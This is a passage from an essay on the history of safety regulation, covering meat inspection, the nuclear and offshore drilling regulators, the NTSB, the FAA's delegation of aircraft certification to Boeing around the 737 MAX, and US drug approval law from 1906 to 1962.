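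American meatpackers had a reason to want government inspection. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how Germany and other European countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881 over fears of disease. US meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. The packers were wary at first, since asking for inspection might suggest that their meat was unsafe. But by 1884 a lobbyist for the packers was proposing a voluntary scheme for exports, which they would pay for. In 1898 a representative of Armour, one of the largest firms, said that inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government".

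*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces an earlier inspection law, from 1891, partly to lobbying by local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the Chicago firms. Newman thinks the Chicago packers mostly rewrote hostile bills instead of starting with their own. According to *The Big Meat* (2018), they did this in 1906, when they blocked a bill that would have hurt them, then won inspection at public expense and rules that also covered smaller firms.

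This is strong evidence that the industry acted deliberately, which is the third part of the standard. The second part is more doubtful, because it isn't clear that the packers' changes made the law worse for the public. Taxpayers had to pay for inspection, but that may have made it more reliable than a fee-funded system such as the steamboat inspections of 1838.

Newman argues that the public lost, since compliance costs drove out smaller competitors and the meat was already safe enough, partly because cooking kills the germs. But Newman acknowledges that the packers sold pork carrying trichinosis, a parasitic disease, and thought meat from diseased animals was edible. Some customers would have undercooked such meat, so inspection probably prevented some illness. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which favours free markets, but the evidence of lobbying doesn't depend on that outlook.

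The packers shaped the law to suit themselves, but this looks like weak capture at most. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) similarly finds that the public interest, industry pressure, and officials and campaigning journalists all played a part in the food and drug law of the same year.

### Taking promotion away from the nuclear regulator

An agency that is also meant to help an industry grow may go easy on safety even if no one lobbies it. A 1954 law put the US Atomic Energy Commission in this position by telling it both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. By the early 1970s, critics inside and outside the commission were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems.

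Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Attitudes were slow to change after the split. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated and found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the old agency.

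American reactors have had no comparable accident since, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s and 1990s. The split is hard to credit for this because other changes affected the same reactors soon after 1974. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons, while operators gained experience. National accident figures can't be used to separate the effects of these changes from those of the split.

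The NRC also deferred to a plant owner in at least one clear case long after the split. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to close it by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

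Other critics say that the NRC became too cautious because it had no duty to promote nuclear power. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of advanced reactors routinely take more than three years. One company, NuScale, spent over $500 million and two million hours preparing its application for a small reactor. The regulator wasn't responsible for all of the delay, because the design changed significantly during the review and the NRC had to repeat some of its work. Dave and colleagues work at two Department of Energy laboratories and are proposing an AI system to speed up reviews, which gives them a reason to emphasise slowness.

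The NRC also recovers nearly all its budget from fees, charging about $318 for each hour of professional work. A reactor company can't take its business to a cheaper regulator, so it has a strong reason to press for shorter reviews.

Congress and the president have recently pushed the NRC towards faster approval. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for advanced reactors and told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wider reform, including an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors. A separate order the same day let the Department of Energy authorise some privately built test reactors without an NRC licence. That order partly reverses the separation of 1974, because the department that promotes nuclear power now judges the safety of those reactors.

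By mid-2026 the NRC had also finalised a set of rules called Part 53. Its older rules suited large reactors cooled by ordinary water, whereas Part 53 can apply to many designs and ties the requirements more closely to risk. Congress had asked for such rules in 2019, so they were not due only to the 2025 order. Dave and colleagues point out that Part 53 changes what the NRC reviews but leaves the slow exchange of documents much as it was.

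A shorter review will show up in the figures within a couple of years, but any loss of safety could take decades to appear because serious reactor accidents are so rare. Early results will therefore tend to make the reforms look good, whether or not they are wise.

### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties and inspected the rigs. After the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, the Interior Secretary broke up the agency. By October 2011, separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

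The break-up followed many accusations of capture. Carpenter and Moss quote a newspaper column from that June that called the agency a "rubber stamp" for BP, the company drilling the well. They regard capture there as plausible but unproven. The agency may instead have been doing what presidents and Congress wanted, which was to produce more oil and revenue. If so, moving the inspectors to a new office would help only as long as politicians were willing to accept less oil and revenue.

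In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the new safety bureau was still relying on investigation and enforcement procedures from before the disaster. Separating the functions hadn't given the inspectors better methods. This doesn't show that the split was a mistake, since the bureau might have done even worse as part of the old agency.

### Separate accident investigators

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to ask whether its own rules were to blame. The Board of Trade was in this position after the *Titanic* sank, because it had written the lifeboat rule and also requested the British inquiry. An outside judge led the inquiry, and the Board drew criticism.

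Congress dealt with the problem more permanently through the NTSB. It set up the board in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also included the aviation and railroad regulators. In 1974 it made the board fully independent, reasoning that investigators who might have to criticise a department shouldn't belong to it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes to regulators, companies and anyone else who could prevent a repeat. It can't issue rules or fines. The Department of Transportation must reply to a recommendation within 90 days but may decline to adopt it. Parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, which partly separates the inquiry from disputes over who should pay.

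The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That shows it has influence, but it doesn't measure how many lives the board has saved, because easy recommendations count as much as difficult ones. Flying has become far safer since the 1960s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, and some of those improvements began with the board's findings.

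An expensive recommendation can take decades to carry out, as one did on the railroads. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for a system that would stop a train automatically if the crew made a mistake. Congress did not require one on the main lines until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020. In the meantime, about 300 people died in more than 150 accidents that the board investigated and believed the system could have prevented.

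## Expertise and how regulators acquire it

A regulator has to judge a machine before anything has gone wrong, unlike accident investigators, who can spend a year or more studying the wreckage of a single crash. The regulator also usually knows less about the machine than the company that built it. Agencies are supposed to manage this through their expertise, but people use "expertise" to mean three different things.

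A regulator's expertise consists of credentials, experience and access to information that only the firms have, such as test results and design files. An agency acquires credentials by hiring people who trained elsewhere, such as chemists or aircraft engineers. Its officials gain experience by staying in the job. An agency can have any of the three without the others. For example, a newly hired engineer may lack the experience to recognise a bad repair, and a veteran inspector may lack access to the maintenance records.

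The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, recently had trouble with both its inspectors' experience and their access to information while overseeing maintenance at United Airlines. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found 33% of posts vacant and high turnover among inspectors. The inspectors also struggled to get safety data from the airline, and some didn't know they could ask for it. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the travel budget was also too small.

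### Learning on the job

Glock (2022) argues in *The Novice Administrative State* that the founders of the first American regulatory commissions wanted commissioners who would learn the subject in office, and seldom looked for people who already knew it. This contradicts the account historians have often given, in which reformers of the Progressive Era (roughly 1890 to 1920) took the control of business away from party politicians and gave it to impartial experts.

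The early railroad commissions fit this argument well. Massachusetts created the first permanent one in 1869 and gave it power only to investigate. Charles Francis Adams, who served on it and became a well-known authority on railroads, wrote that the country had no trained people for such work, so they "had got to be found and then educated". In Illinois, Governor Shelby Cullom wanted full-time commissioners who would become "students" of transportation. One delegate to California's constitutional convention of 1878 thought a commissioner could learn the job in a year.

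Many states chose commissioners in ways that had little to do with qualifications. By 1891, 17 states had commissions with power to regulate railroads. Voters elected the commissioners in five of these states, and legislators chose them in two. A survey from the period found that only Georgia had any legal requirements for who could serve. Its three commissioners had to be a lawyer, a businessman, and a person with railroad experience.

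Commissioners who had to learn the subject needed to stay long enough to use what they learned. When Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, it gave members overlapping six-year terms so that some experienced members would always remain. The economist Frank Dixon complained in 1905 that a state commissioner with a two-year term left office just as he was becoming useful.

### Commissions in place of juries

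Glock thinks the founders were mainly trying to replace juries. The common law had long required railroads to charge reasonable rates and treat similar customers alike. In the 1870s, several farming states began to punish railroads that failed to do so. But nobody could predict what a jury would consider reasonable, and two juries might disagree about the same rate.

Many lawyers also thought juries were prejudiced against railroads. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge who became the first chairman of the ICC, wrote in 1883 that many people saw each verdict against a railroad as money recovered from a "heartless tyrant". Cooley wanted commissioners to act as "friendly umpires" between the companies and the public.

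Legislators could not abolish juries in these cases, because the federal and state constitutions guaranteed jury trials in ordinary civil lawsuits. Instead, they gave commissions two powers that left juries with less to decide.

The first power let the Illinois commission draw up a schedule of reasonable rates that counted as prima facie evidence in court. If the state took a railroad to court for charging more, the jury had to treat the commission's rate as reasonable unless the railroad proved otherwise. Congress had used the same rule of evidence against steamboat owners in 1838.

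Later commissions could also order a railroad to change its future rates. If the railroad refused, the commission asked a court of equity to enforce the order. Equity was a separate branch of law in which judges sat without juries. Commissions could use it because they sought to change future conduct, whereas a claim for damages or a criminal penalty would have needed a jury. A railroad that still refused was in contempt of court, which the judge could also punish without a jury.

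Judges came to see the commissions as a cure for vague laws. In 1888 a federal judge upheld an Iowa law with heavy penalties because the commission's rates made clear what railroads had to do. In 1896 Kentucky's highest court struck down a law that had no commission, since each jury could have applied a different standard. The Supreme Court limited the commissions at first, rejecting in 1890 a Minnesota law that made the commission's rates final and left the railroad no chance to contest them in court. By 1912, however, the Court would ask only whether "substantial evidence" supported an ICC order, the test judges already used for a jury's verdict.

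The debates in Congress also support Glock's theory. Representative John Reagan of Texas, who spoke for many rural radicals, wanted customers to be able to sue railroads directly before an honest jury. He suspected that a commission would favour the railroads, an early version of the worry about regulatory capture. Established business interests did prefer a commission. This complicates Huntington's account, in which farmers were among the main supporters of the ICC, because many farmers wanted Congress to regulate railroads but distrusted the use of a commission to do it.

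The theory works better for freight rates than for dangerous machinery. A commission could correct a bad freight rate the following year, but a novice who passed a weak boiler might get people killed. Congress had required the supervising steamboat inspectors of 1852 to be specialists.

### Who the commissioners were

Glock also compiled the backgrounds of everyone appointed to five federal commissions up to 1935.

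| Commission | Appointments | Knew the subject beforehand | Lawyers | Politicians | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission, from 1887 | 43 | 22 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Federal Trade Commission, from 1914 | 25 | 6 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Federal Radio Commission and its successor, from 1927 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Federal Power Commission, from 1930 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, from 1934 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

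Glock concludes that expertise in the subject was the exception among commissioners, "at least in the early years". That is clearly right for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where fewer than a quarter of members had specialist knowledge of competition law. It is less obvious for the ICC, where about half had some experience of railroads. Of the 99 appointees to all five commissions, 51 knew the subject beforehand, because the three newest commissions recruited very differently from the older two.

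However, Glock defines expertise generously, counting anyone who had worked for a railroad, even as a brakeman. Of the 22 ICC members with experience, 14 had gained the most important part of that experience in state or federal railroad agencies. These 14 are better evidence for learning on the job than for recruiting experts from outside.

Letters from the time show what presidents looked for in commissioners. Grover Cleveland wanted the first ICC to represent different parts of the country. He gave one seat to William Morrison, a former congressman, though Cullom complained that Morrison knew "nothing about the subject whatever". Augustus Schoonmaker, a New York politician, admitted that he knew little about railways when he accepted another seat. Woodrow Wilson's staff praised the first FTC nominees for their "wide, varied" business careers.

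Glock's figures cover the commissioners, who made the final decisions, but not their staff. At New York's constitutional convention in 1915, a supporter of a conservation commission said it could employ experts when it needed them but should not be "made up of specialists". A commission could therefore have novices at the top and trained people below, and the figures don't measure how much it knew as a whole.

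In 1935, the Supreme Court for the first time based a decision explicitly on the expertise of commissioners. In *Humphrey's Executor*, it called the FTC a "body of experts" and gave this as a reason to protect its members from dismissal. The case arose after President Roosevelt removed William Humphrey, a former congressman who had asked him to consult a senator about keeping the job.

### The scientific bureaus

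When Congress wanted scientists, it usually put them in bureaus inside ordinary government departments. The heads of these bureaus did not need Senate approval, so politicians had fewer chances to trade the jobs for favours.

Many of the bureau chiefs had excellent credentials. Daniel Salmon, who ran the Bureau of Animal Industry for 21 years after Congress created it in 1884, was a veterinarian who had studied at Cornell and in Paris. Harvey Wiley, who led the Bureau of Chemistry until 1912, had a medical degree and further training in chemistry at Harvard and in Germany. Gifford Pinchot studied at the French national forestry school before taking over the Division of Forestry in 1898.

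The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) how some of these bureaus used their knowledge to gain power. Chiefs who stayed for many years recruited trained staff and showed that they could do useful work that nobody else could. They also won the support of groups that had little else in common, which made it politically difficult for Congress to refuse what the bureau wanted. Wiley, for example, campaigned alongside women's clubs, doctors and state food chemists for the food and drug law of 1906, which gave the Bureau of Chemistry much of the enforcement work.

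In Carpenter's account, a bureau's influence comes from its reputation, which can be better than the evidence behind it. From 1902, Wiley fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers, whom newspapers nicknamed the "Poison Squad", and concluded that several were harmful. The trials made Wiley famous, but they were small and had no separate comparison group. President Theodore Roosevelt later appointed a board of outside scientists to check the work, and they found that small amounts of one preservative, sodium benzoate, were harmless.

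The bureaus could hire specialists because universities already taught chemistry, veterinary medicine and forestry. Nobody taught railroad regulation in 1887, so the ICC had to train its own people. An agency for a new technology may also find that nearly all the experts work for the companies it regulates.

### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

Britain's alkali inspectors knew more chemistry than many of the factory owners they regulated. The FAA, by contrast, could never hope to hire as many aircraft engineers as Boeing employs, and Boeing's engineers know each design in much more detail than the agency's staff do. The FAA therefore lets some of Boeing's engineers do part of its work.

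The FAA approves an aircraft in three stages. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. The Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme lets a company do some of this work on the government's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that represents the regulator and sits within the company.

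For a new design, the process works roughly like this:

1. Boeing proposes how it will show that the design meets each safety requirement.
2. The FAA decides which parts to check itself and which to leave to the unit.
3. Members of the unit, who are Boeing employees, review the company's tests and analyses and decide whether they meet the requirements.
4. The FAA issues the type certificate. It also supervises the unit.

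Delegating reviews to manufacturers' employees spares the FAA from having to build a second engineering department, but it means that the reviewers and the designers have the same employer. The 1838 steamboat inspectors had a similar conflict of interest because each owner paid them a fee. The FAA also had few people to supervise the reviewers. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members.

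### The 737 MAX crashes

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. It was the twelfth model derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), so the FAA amended an existing type certificate instead of issuing a new one. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

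The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) explains how the FAA missed the danger. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it had serious gaps. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old aircraft model, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

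Part of the problem was that MCAS had changed during development. The original version could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, gives more evidence about the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system moved the tail without a command, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign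 that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

The House Transportation Committee blamed mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general, who does not work for either party in Congress, also found that the FAA had an incomplete picture of MCAS. The investigators differed more about how to divide the blame between Boeing, for withholding information, and the FAA, for not finding it.

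The FAA mainly lacked access to information. More engineers might have asked better questions, but they would still have needed to know about the simulator test and the stronger version of MCAS. In another dispute, the FAA had the knowledge but did not use it. According to the House investigators, FAA specialists warned that fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

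Boeing also influenced work that the FAA had kept for itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that during the review of whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but made several changes:

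- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses for its ODA unit.
- Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a command from the pilot.
- Before the FAA delegates certain decisions about critical features, it must check the company's assumptions about how people will react.

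The disclosure rule deals most directly with what went wrong on the MAX. The protections for unit members help only if members are willing to report pressure from their own managers. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General was still not sure that the FAA's methods could identify future high-risk problems at the Boeing unit. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

The FAA appears to have delegated less of the important design work since then. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew warnings and other critical areas. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The FAA approved the largest version, the 737-10, in October (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for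 deliveries*).

The FAA's oversight of factory work was a separate weakness. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not secured it properly after a repair. Auditors were already examining how the FAA oversaw Boeing's factories at the time. The resulting audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), concluded that these processes were not effective. Flying's *DOT Audit* reports that the auditors made 16 recommendations.

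### How Boeing got its powers back

In 2019, after the crashes, the FAA took over the final check of each new 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and government inspectors would share this work, issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks.

This arrangement let the FAA test the expertise it borrowed from Boeing. If Boeing's staff were more lenient than the government's inspectors, they should have found fewer problems during their weeks. After eight months, the FAA reported comparable findings from both sides, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the power to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

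The result is encouraging, but Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in future. The FAA also gave no defect counts when it announced the decision, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how close the findings were.

The FAA has also allowed Boeing to build more aircraft, raising its monthly limit on 737 MAX production in steps from 38 to 47, according to Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026). In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit, which covers the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the last audit of supplier oversight was in 2008. The new audit will also examine the FAA's revised method for assessing risk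 at manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (airliners.de).

### The cost of borrowing expertise

A regulator that knows less than the firms has to rely on their knowledge, and the more it does so, the harder it becomes to disagree with them. If the FAA stopped delegating altogether, it would need many more engineers or take much longer to approve aircraft, and its inspectors would spend time on routine checks. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, defended the July decision partly by arguing that inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production.

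Regulators can delegate some work more safely than other work. Government inspectors can examine finished aircraft and compare their results with the company's, as they did in alternate weeks. If Boeing's checks become lax, repeating a sample of them will probably reveal it. A safety assessment of a new design is much harder to check by sampling, because a mistaken assumption may affect every page. Regulators can also check only what they know about, and government teams that test AI models have the same problem.

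A regulator that delegates reviews to a company still needs some experts of its own, particularly for new or critical features. They need enough knowledge to choose which parts to review, though not as much as the company's whole engineering staff, and enough authority to insist on their view when the regulator's managers would prefer to agree with the company.

Closer review can take a long time. The MAX-7's approval took almost a decade, though part of that went on fixing real defects, such as one in the anti-ice system, which could have overheated and damaged the structure around the engine. A larger FAA staff might have done the work faster. But many of the engineers the FAA would want to hire already work for Boeing or its suppliers, so even an agency that tries to build its own expertise may have to recruit from the industry it regulates.

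## Approval before sale: medicines and the burden of proof

Under premarket approval, a product cannot go on sale until a regulator judges it acceptable. Boeing, for example, could not deliver any 737 MAX-7s to airlines while the FAA was reviewing the plane. Premarket approval is the strongest power an agency can hold over a product, because doubt counts against the maker, who has to prove that the product is acceptable.

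The first national drug law in the US, passed in 1906, did not give the government the power to approve medicines before sale. Congress added that power in 1938 and strengthened it in 1962, so American drug regulators have worked under three different burdens of proof.

### The 1906 Act

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded products from interstate trade, but companies did not need permission to sell a new medicine. The government could prosecute the seller or ask a court to condemn a shipment, and either way it had to prove its case. In 1911 President Taft told Congress that the government had won more than 800 criminal cases and that courts had condemned more than 450 shipments, though these figures include food.

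In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court narrowed the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, with three justices dissenting. Prosecutors had charged the seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" with making claims he knew to be false. Justice Holmes held that Congress had banned only false statements about what a product was, such as its ingredients, and not "mistaken praise" of what it could do. He reasoned in part that Congress had given questions of misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, whose staff could identify an ingredient but were not an obvious choice to judge a cure.

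Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916). But the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so it could not punish someone who sincerely believed in a useless medicine. The Bureau had more success in cases that a laboratory test could settle. In 1916 it tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine, according to *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky's essay recommending the drug regulator as a model for AI.

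The leading case on harmful ingredients, *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Company* (1914), concerned food. The government had seized 625 sacks of flour that a mill had bleached with nitrogen peroxide gas, which left traces of nitrites. The trial judge told the jury that adding any poison broke the law, whether or not the flour could hurt anyone. The Supreme Court disagreed and said the government had to show that the added substance "may" make the food injurious.

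Under the Court's test, the government had to prove only that a product could cause injury, although Lindsey argues in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* that regulators had to prove it actively harmful. The government still had to find the product, pay for the science and persuade a jury, usually after people had begun to eat it.

### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says that a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger and that medical journals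 had already reported it. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Ballentine points out that Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the medicine a "solution".

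A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. It passed in June 1938 with a new section on untested drugs, which required the maker of a new drug to submit full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labels. The Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, so the government no longer had to show that the drug was dangerous.

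An application still took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Secretary refused it or extended the period, to 180 days at most. A drug could therefore reach the market because officials had run out of time.

The maker also didn't have to prove that the drug worked. In practice, the FDA considered whether a drug worked if it was both dangerous and potentially life-saving. The political scientist David Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that one FDA commissioner said a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market.

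### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It was already on sale in dozens of countries when an American company applied for FDA approval in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer in her first month at the agency, judged the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug despite heavy pressure from the company. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961. Javorsky puts the number of affected children worldwide at 10,000 or more.

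The 1938 Act had therefore kept thalidomide off the American market, though this took an unusually stubborn official. Its rules for testing were much weaker, and makers could give doctors unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took tablets from American sources early in pregnancy.

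Congress was already considering a drug bill, but for a different reason. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that charged high prices for new medicines of doubtful value. The alarm over thalidomide helped the bill pass, and the final law dealt with both problems. In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, Congress made these main changes:

- A company could not sell a new drug until the government had actually approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing, but missing the deadline no longer put the drug on sale.
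- The maker had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, from well-controlled studies that included tests on patients.
- Regulators could demand the results of animal tests before a company tried a drug on people. Researchers had to obtain patients' consent, unless they thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.
- After approval, the maker had to keep records and report problems. The government could withdraw approval if new evidence meant that the drug was no longer shown to be safe or effective.

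| Law | What the maker had to show before sale | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | The drug stayed on sale |
| 1938 | That it was safe | The drug went on sale after 60 days |
| 1962 | That it was safe and effective | The drug stayed off the market |

Applications also became much longer. One company, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. These were different kinds of drug, and the biggest proportional jump probably came before the new rules took effect, so the amendments don't explain all of the growth.

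### How a drug is approved today

The U.S. Code still bars the sale of a new drug without an approval in effect. A typical drug goes through these stages:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals.
2. The company sends the FDA these results and a plan for testing on people. Trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
3. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment, often in several thousand patients.
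4. The company applies for approval. FDA scientists examine the data and the proposed label, and inspectors may visit the factory. The usual target is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, after a 60-day initial check.
5. Once the drug is on sale, the company reports side effects. The FDA can require new warnings or further studies, or withdraw the drug.

Medicines need monitoring after they go on sale because trials are too small to detect rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

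The standard of proof also leaves room for judgement. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest scientific standards. Officials have to decide how much imperfection to accept in trials, and stricter standards usually delay approval.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one. Both mistakes can kill people, and reducing one often increases the other.

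Suppose that companies submit 100 new drugs. All the numbers in this example are invented. Ninety of the drugs would each save 100 lives a year, and the other ten are harmful. A two-year review would catch eight of the harmful ones. The cost of the delay is

90 drugs × 100 lives × 2 years = 18,000 lives

The review therefore saves lives overall only if each harmful drug it catches would have killed more than 18,000 ÷ 8 = 2,250 people.

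The length of the review matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose a one-year review would catch seven of the harmful drugs, while the delay would lead to 9,000 deaths. The review would save lives overall only if those seven drugs would have killed more than about 1,290 people each, on average. A second year would lead to another 9,000 deaths and catch one more drug, so it would be worthwhile only if that drug alone would have killed more than 9,000 people. The two-year review could look reasonable as a whole even if its second year did more harm than good. By contrast, the animal tests that would have shown the Elixir to be toxic would have taken very little time.

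The example leaves out drugs that companies never develop because approval costs too much. It also leaves out older treatments that patients could take while waiting for a good drug. If an older treatment works nearly as well, the delay does much less harm.

Regulators have a reason to worry more about harmful approvals than about delays. When an approved drug injures people, newspapers can name the victims and Congress can ask who approved it. The people who die waiting for a drug usually can't be identified, and their families may never learn that it existed. Javorsky admires the FDA but thinks officials' fear of a bad approval has raised costs and reduced innovation.

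Approval is also a single decision about a drug that may help some patients and injure others. Seidman quotes William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, two critics of the 1962 system, who wanted doctors to weigh the risks for each patient. But doctors would need reliable evidence to do this, and before 1962 they got much of their information from the companies selling the drugs.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

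The economist Peltzman's (1973) *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active chemical never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–62. In simplified notation, it was:

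new drugs this year = a + b × ln(recent prescriptions) + c × ln(recent spending on doctors) − k × (new drugs introduced so far)

A bigger market should attract more new drugs, and a large stock of existing drugs should leave less room for new ones. Peltzman's model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

Peltzman concluded that the 1962 amendments had mostly kept out drugs that doctors would have found useful. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but they hardly had. By Seidman's summary, patients saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million in benefits from new ones and about $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

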